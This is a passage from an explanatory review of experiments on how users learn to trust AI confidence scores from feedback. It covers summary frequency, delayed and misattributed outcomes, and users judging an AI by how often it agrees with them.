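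This mechanism may not carry over to an AI whose answers are either right or wrong, since users can't mistake a wrong answer for a mediocre one. An average would still make each error less noticeable. If an AI has been right in 16 of 20 answers at one confidence level, another error lowers its accuracy from 80% to 76%. If it has been right in 80 of 100, another error lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

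### More frequent feedback and shorter summaries

An average over a few recent cases can be almost as noisy as the individual outcomes. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, tested summaries of different lengths on 972 students. In each of 300 trials, the students saw a square or triangle made of vertical or horizontal bars, predicted whether an arrow would point left or right, and then found out the answer. In one version of the task, only the direction of the bars helped predict the arrow's direction, and in the other, the shape helped too.

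Some students also got a summary every 10 or 20 trials. It covered the most recent trials, all the trials so far, or both. Depending on the group, it showed the student's percentage correct, how well each clue predicted the arrow, how much the student had relied on each clue, or the last two together. The table compares accuracy in the last 100 trials between students who were shown their percentage correct and students who saw only outcomes.

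| Summary added to outcomes | Only one clue informative | Both clues informative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 71.1% |
| Recent trials | 71.3% | 69.7% |
| All trials | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| Both | 76.9% | 72.2% |

Always following the better clue would have been right about 80% of the time, so the students had room to improve. But no type of summary consistently helped. Recent summaries on their own were usually harmful when they had an effect, although figures on how well each clue predicted the arrow sped up early learning in the version with one useless clue.

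Castellan suggests that noise may be the reason. A percentage based on the last 10 trials varies about three times as much as one based on 100 trials, and four and a half times as much as one based on 200. A student with a true accuracy of 75% could easily see 60% in one summary and 90% in the next, and change a good strategy for no reason. Yet students who got both the recent and the full figures did better than those who got only one, so noise in the recent figure can't be the whole explanation.

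The summaries described the students' accuracy, their use of the clues or how well the clues predicted the arrow, and none resembled a calibration table. The experiment shows that short-term figures can be worse than no summary, but not that adding a calibration summary to outcome feedback would fail.

Lurie and Swaminathan (2009), in *Is timely information always better?*, tested feedback frequency more directly in four experiments on managing stock. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data* describes the first, in which 76 students ran a shop selling a perishable product whose demand varied randomly from day to day. Some students ordered and saw their results daily, and others every three or six days. All of them eventually saw the demand for each day.

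The students with daily feedback made less profit, especially when demand varied widely. They seemed to give too much weight to the previous day's demand, like a learner with a large step. Lurie and Swaminathan report that, across the four experiments, people who got more frequent feedback focused on recent data and failed to compare results over longer periods.

In this first experiment, students with daily feedback also placed more orders, which gave them more opportunities to react to noise. Similarly, a user who gets outcome feedback on an AI must decide again with each new case whether to trust it. But a user who saw every outcome and changed how they read the AI's confidence scores only once a week might avoid the problem.

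Frequent feedback can also help if it shows people many more outcomes. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from Culverhouse College of Business, describes a similar stock game in which players saw a new result every few seconds and could adjust their strategy at any time. They saw hundreds of outcomes instead of a few dozen and made better decisions than players in earlier experiments. Lurie and Swaminathan's groups all saw the same number of days, so daily feedback gave them no extra evidence.

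### When a quick reaction is right

A large step is a mistake only if the AI is stable. Suppose an update lowers the accuracy of the AI's "90%" answers from 80% to 50%. On average, a user with a step of 0.3 will read "90%" as less than 70% after two answers, and a user with a step of 0.1 will do so after four. A user who averages all the answers, including 100 from before the update, will need 51. If that user would be right 70% of the time alone, following the AI for those extra 50 or so answers will lead to about ten more wrong answers. This is more than the user with a step of 0.3 would get wrong through overreaction in 300 answers from a stable AI.

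Running averages of ratings can also hide a decline in quality. The researcher Soykoth and Pahuja interviewed mentioned a television station's app that got worse after a major update, while its average rating stayed fairly high.

Continuing to adjust can help even when the overall task doesn't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) gives an example of a stable problem in which a learning program that keeps adjusting does better than any program that settles on one answer. Something similar could happen with an AI whose overall accuracy is constant but whose hard cases come in runs, such as a batch of poor-quality scans. A user who becomes more cautious after two errors may then be right to stay cautious for the rest of the batch.

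The best step therefore depends on how often the AI or its cases change, which users rarely know. If the developer announces each update, users can start a new count. Without announcements, a designer could show each new outcome beside the running average, but Lembregts and colleagues found that people who saw both reacted to one bad score as strongly as people who saw only the individual scores. Showing a recent average beside the full one may work better, since Castellan's students did best with that combination when the figures showed their percentage correct.

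## What happens when outcomes arrive late or never?

In most of the experiments so far, people found out within seconds whether an answer was right. Outside the laboratory, they may wait months. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give college admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking as examples. Some outcomes never arrive. A college that rejects an applicant, for example, won't find out how that applicant would have done.

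When outcomes arrive late, users face three problems. They have to make decisions before the first outcome arrives, they forget the AI's output and the reasons for it, and they may attribute an outcome to the wrong case.

### A 30-day delay at 20 cases a day

Suppose a user handles 20 cases a day with the running example's AI, and every outcome takes 30 days to arrive. The user makes 600 decisions before seeing the first outcome. After that, 20 outcomes arrive each day, but each is for a case from a month earlier. Telling a true 75% from a true 90% takes about 165 cases. Without the delay, the user would have those outcomes in just over eight days. With it, they take just over 38 days, and the user has made about 765 decisions by then.

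Waiting for outcomes hurts some users more than others. The 75% user from the first section loses two right answers in every hundred cases by taking the scores at face value. That user would lose 12 in the first 600 cases, while the 50% user would lose none.

The wait for outcomes starts again whenever the AI changes. In the earlier example, an update lowers the accuracy of "90%" answers from 80% to 50%. The user sees four such answers a day, so 120 go by before the first outcome from the new version arrives. A user who is right 70% of the time alone and keeps following the AI will get about 24 more of those answers wrong than they would alone. The outcomes that arrive during that month all come from the old version, so only an announcement of the update could warn the user, whether the feedback is given as single outcomes or as summaries.

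If the system stores each confidence score with its answer, it can match scores to outcomes after any delay and produce the same five rows of the calibration summary. Once outcomes arrive regularly, the delay only makes the summary less current. Delay may do much more harm to feedback on a single answer. In the learning rule that Li and Steyvers fitted, people need both the outcome and the score to adjust their sensitivity to confidence. A user who learns that an answer from last month was wrong, but can't remember whether the AI's confidence was 60% or 90%, can only trust the AI a little less in general. They have probably also forgotten details of the case, such as a blurred photograph. The system can restore some of this context by showing the original case, the score and the user's decision next to the outcome.

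Crediting outcomes to the wrong cases distorts what the user learns. Suppose a user attaches a share *m* of outcomes to other cases at random. If the AI is right with probability *c* at some confidence level and *c̄* overall, that level will appear to be right

$$(1-m)\,c + m\,\bar{c}$$

of the time. If the user misplaces half the outcomes, the AI's 75% accuracy at the top level looks like 67.5%, and its 45% at the bottom looks like 52.5%. If they misplace all of them, every level looks 60% accurate and the scores seem worthless. More outcomes don't help, because the new ones go astray at the same rate.

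Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make up for misjudging how long outcomes take to arrive. Rahmandad (2005), in *Three essays on modeling dynamic organizational processes*, simulated four learning algorithms, from simple to sophisticated, on a resource allocation task. Misperceived delays significantly impeded learning in all four.

### Delays of a few seconds

Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003) tested short feedback delays by teaching people to sort pictures into categories (*Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*). In the rule-based task, people could put the solution into words, for example "large circles with steep lines belong to category A". In the information-integration task, the category depended on a combination of features that is hard to describe. Some participants got feedback immediately, and others waited 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds.

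The delay did not affect accuracy in the rule-based task. It lowered accuracy in the information-integration task because more people resorted to simple rules that didn't fit. One theory is that information-integration learning depends on brain activity that fades within seconds, so a later reward signal has nothing left to strengthen.

The harm from delayed feedback, however, seems to depend on what people see while they wait, not on time alone. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, varied the image shown during the delay. Delay harmed information-integration learning when that image resembled the pictures people were sorting, but not when it was a fixed, less similar pattern. The harm was also smaller when people who made a mistake were told the correct category rather than only that they were wrong. A Chinese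 study, *反馈延迟与掩蔽类型对知觉类别学习的影响* ("The effect of feedback delay and mask type on perceptual category learning"), compared delays of half a second and three seconds. The longer delay harmed learning when a striped image filled the gap but not when the screen was black.

While waiting for an outcome, an AI user works on more cases of the same sort, which is closer to the harmful condition. But learning what confidence scores mean is closer to the rule-based task, because a score is a single visible number and a rule like "trust it at 80% and above" is easy to put into words. The information-integration task is more like getting a feel for which combinations of score, image quality and subject go with mistakes. Users can learn those combinations from a stream of outcomes but not from a calibration table, so delay may remove much of the stream's advantage over the table.

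Delayed feedback can also hurt rule-based learning, but Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009), in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, found this effect only when the task placed heavy demands on working memory. People's remembered cutoffs drifted during the wait, and the drift did less damage when the cutoffs lay on several different features instead of one. A user who tries to remember a corrected reading for each of five confidence levels has five numbers on the same scale to keep track of, compared with one for a user with a single cutoff at 80%.

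*Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, by Smith, Boomer and colleagues, came closest to comparing single outcomes with summaries. Participants got feedback either immediately after each trial or at the end of each block of trials. The deferred feedback grouped successes and failures separately. It eliminated information-integration learning but left rule-based learning intact.

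Such feedback resembles an overall accuracy summary. It doesn't show which answers were wrong, but people can try a rule for a whole block and see how well it did. An AI user could follow the AI only when its confidence is 80% or higher for a week, then compare the result with the week before. That would be a slow way to learn how accurate the AI is at each of five confidence levels, which a calibration table would show directly. All these experiments involved waits far shorter than 30 days, so they show little about forgetting over weeks.

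### Delays in a changing system

Research on dynamic decisions, in which each choice affects the situation the person faces next, has used longer sequences. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, had MIT students manage a simulated inventory for 30 periods at a time by choosing how much to produce. Diehl varied how strongly production affected sales and whether the effect came immediately, after two periods or after four. The score was the lowest achievable cost divided by the student's actual cost, so a perfect player would score 1.

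Students scored 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a delay of two periods and 0.53 with a delay of four, averaged over the different strengths of the effects on sales. Stronger effects made their performance worse, but Diehl did not detect an effect of delay length. Only nine students completed the experiment, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and they knew the length of the delay before each trial.

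Diehl and Sterman (1995) varied the delay again in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*. Größler, Bleijenbergh and Vennix (2011) review both studies in *10 years on average doesn’t mean 10 years in any case*, and say the results are partly mixed but generally point to worse performance with longer delays. They also describe experiments by Berndt Brehmer in which people directed fire crews. Some delays slowed the crews' reactions, and others slowed reports of their success to headquarters. People didn't adjust their decisions to the delays, even when Brehmer had told them that the delays existed.

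The inventory task is a poor model of learning to read confidence scores, because a student who overproduces changes next month's sales, whereas a user who rejects an AI's answer doesn't usually change the accuracy of its next one. Late reports from a fire crew are more like late news about an AI's answers, but Brehmer's participants were trying to put out a fire, not to judge a source's reliability. His result is mainly a warning that telling users "outcomes take 30 days" may not be enough to make them allow for the delay.

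### Blaming the wrong AI

When several AIs contribute to one result, the user also has to work out which of them was at fault. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. They analysed results from 26 players, who each played six games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, the player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. The final score appeared at the end of the game.

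Neither AI gave the best possible advice. The defence AI favoured sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, although players generally scored higher when they sent them later and more gradually. The attack AI favoured attacking early, but attack timing affected the score less.

After a bad game, players often kept the same defence and delayed their attacks instead, although the timing of attacks mattered less. Parakh and Feigh call this biased error attribution, and suggest that players took a loss as a sign of too little defence and so held aircraft in reserve.

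The evidence is limited. Judging by the standard errors, the main comparison of attack timing uses only 27 pairs of consecutive games. Every player had to wait for the final score, so the experiment can't show whether faster feedback would have helped players assign blame more accurately. Players could also watch the running score, so the outcome wasn't fully hidden until the end. Half of the players saw a confidence score with each recommendation, but Parakh and Feigh analysed everyone together, so the results don't show whether anyone learned how reliable those scores were.

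A calibration summary would not have solved the players' problem either. The two AIs shared one final score, so nobody could mark a particular recommendation right or wrong, or count how often an AI was right at each confidence level. The designer would first have to find a separate measure of success for each AI. Damage to each carrier is an obvious candidate, but imperfect, because the two AIs compete for the same five aircraft.

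### Judging an AI by whether it agrees

Users who never see outcomes still form an opinion of the AI. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues' participants were about as easily persuaded by an unreliable AI as by a reliable one, but the two AIs had agreed with participants equally often. Lu and Yin tested what happens when agreement varies. In three experiments, online workers predicted whether people who had met through speed dating would want to see their date again. The workers answered first, then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction without a confidence score, and could change their answer.

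The first experiment had 301 participants. It began with 20 cases in which most people confidently choose the same answer, but that answer is wrong in six of them. Depending on the group, the model gave the popular answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. It was right in 70% of them in every group, so participants could not infer its accuracy from how often it agreed with them. They received no feedback. All participants then judged the same ten difficult cases with the same predictions from the model.

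People whose model had agreed with them more often were more willing to switch to its answer on the difficult cases. The groups with the least and most agreement differed by about half a standard deviation. People who had seen more agreement followed the model more whether it was right or wrong, and they rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable.

The second experiment, with 466 participants, added a summary of the model's overall accuracy. In the first 20 cases, the model agreed with the popular answer 50% or 80% of the time and was right 50% or 80% of the time. Participants saw the accuracy figure before the difficult cases. They relied more on the model when its accuracy was higher, by about a third of a standard deviation, and past agreement no longer had a reliable effect.

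People who saw that the model was 80% accurate relied on it slightly less, if anything, when it had agreed with them more. This could be chance, but it would make sense, because people who know the model's accuracy can use how often it agrees with them to judge their own. Someone who agrees with an 80% accurate model only half the time must have been right in 30% to 70% of cases, while someone who agrees with it 80% of the time must have been right in at least 60%.

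In the third experiment, 402 people again received no information about accuracy. Lu and Yin kept the planned level of agreement constant and varied how sure people would feel when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Among people who had mostly felt sure when they agreed, those who had also felt sure when they disagreed relied on the model less. Among people who had felt unsure when they agreed, confidence in the disagreements made no reliable difference. Lu and Yin suggest that people treat a confident disagreement as an obvious mistake by the model. The actual level of agreement differed between groups, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with the model in at most eight of 12 cases. Selecting people by their behaviour during the experiment may have made the groups differ in other ways.

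Judging an AI by how often it agrees with the user makes some sense, as the experiments with human advisers showed. For yes-or-no questions, if the user and the AI make mistakes independently, it is equivalent to checking the AI against a record of outcomes that is wrong as often as the user is. The table shows how many cases with a stated confidence of 90% a user would need to tell whether the AI is right only 75% of the time in such cases, using the same test as before.

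| User's own accuracy | Agreement if the AI is right 90% of the time | Agreement if the AI is right 75% of the time | Cases needed at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (same as true outcomes) | 90% | 75% | 33 |
| 95% | 86% | 72.5% | 50 |
| 90% | 82% | 70% | 72 |
| 80% | 74% | 65% | 156 |
| 70% | 66% | 60% | 395 |

Giving more weight to cases people feel sure about helps only if their confidence is justified. Participants in the first two experiments felt sure about cases where the popular answer was right only 70% of the time.

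An AI's agreement can also change how users see themselves. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again within three years. Participants made an initial prediction, saw the AI's estimated probability and could then revise their answer. The first 15 cases included ten hard ones, and the AI agreed with the participant's initial answer in one, five or nine of those. About half the groups learned the outcome of each case. Nobody got feedback on the last 15 cases, which the researchers used to measure how much people relied on the AI. The analysis covered 493 people.

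Without outcome feedback, participants whose AI agreed with them in five hard cases rated confidence in their own predictions 0.38 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those whose AI agreed in only one. Agreement in nine cases added perhaps another 0.17 points. With outcome feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence. It also had little effect on how much people relied on the AI, with or without feedback. This result differs from Lu and Yin's first experiment, perhaps because the agreement here came in cases where people felt unsure.

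Outcome feedback lowered reliance. Among people whose AI had mostly disagreed with them, final answers matched the AI's 76% of the time without feedback and 66% with it. The choice of cases may explain part of the drop. Fogliato and colleagues controlled how often the AI agreed with the participant by switching between two predictive models. They defined a hard case as one in which the models gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them was right. An AI built this way would be right in about half the hard cases, although each model was right 66% of the time overall. Participants with feedback learned mostly from cases that made the AI look less accurate than it was.

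### The outcomes that arrive first

Delay can produce a misleading sample even when no experimenter chooses the cases. Suppose an AI predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A return is known on the day it happens, but nobody can confirm a non-return until the 30 days are over. Say the AI predicts "won't return" at 90% confidence for 100 patients who leave on the same day, and it is right about 90 of them. Five of the other ten might be back by day 10. A summary of the outcomes known that day would then contain five predictions at 90% confidence, all wrong. The designer can avoid this by leaving out every case until its 30 days have passed.

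Where there is no fixed deadline, users may not realise that a summary is incomplete. Größler and colleagues describe personnel managers who knew that new employees took 51 months on average to become fully productive, but planned as if every one would take exactly 51 months. In a preliminary experiment, they gave 71 students a hiring problem and found no difference between answers when professors stayed for exactly ten years and when they stayed for ten years on average. Someone who hears that outcomes take 30 days on average could make the same mistake and treat a summary from day 30 as complete. Showing how many answers at each confidence level are still waiting for an outcome would make it clear that the summary is incomplete.
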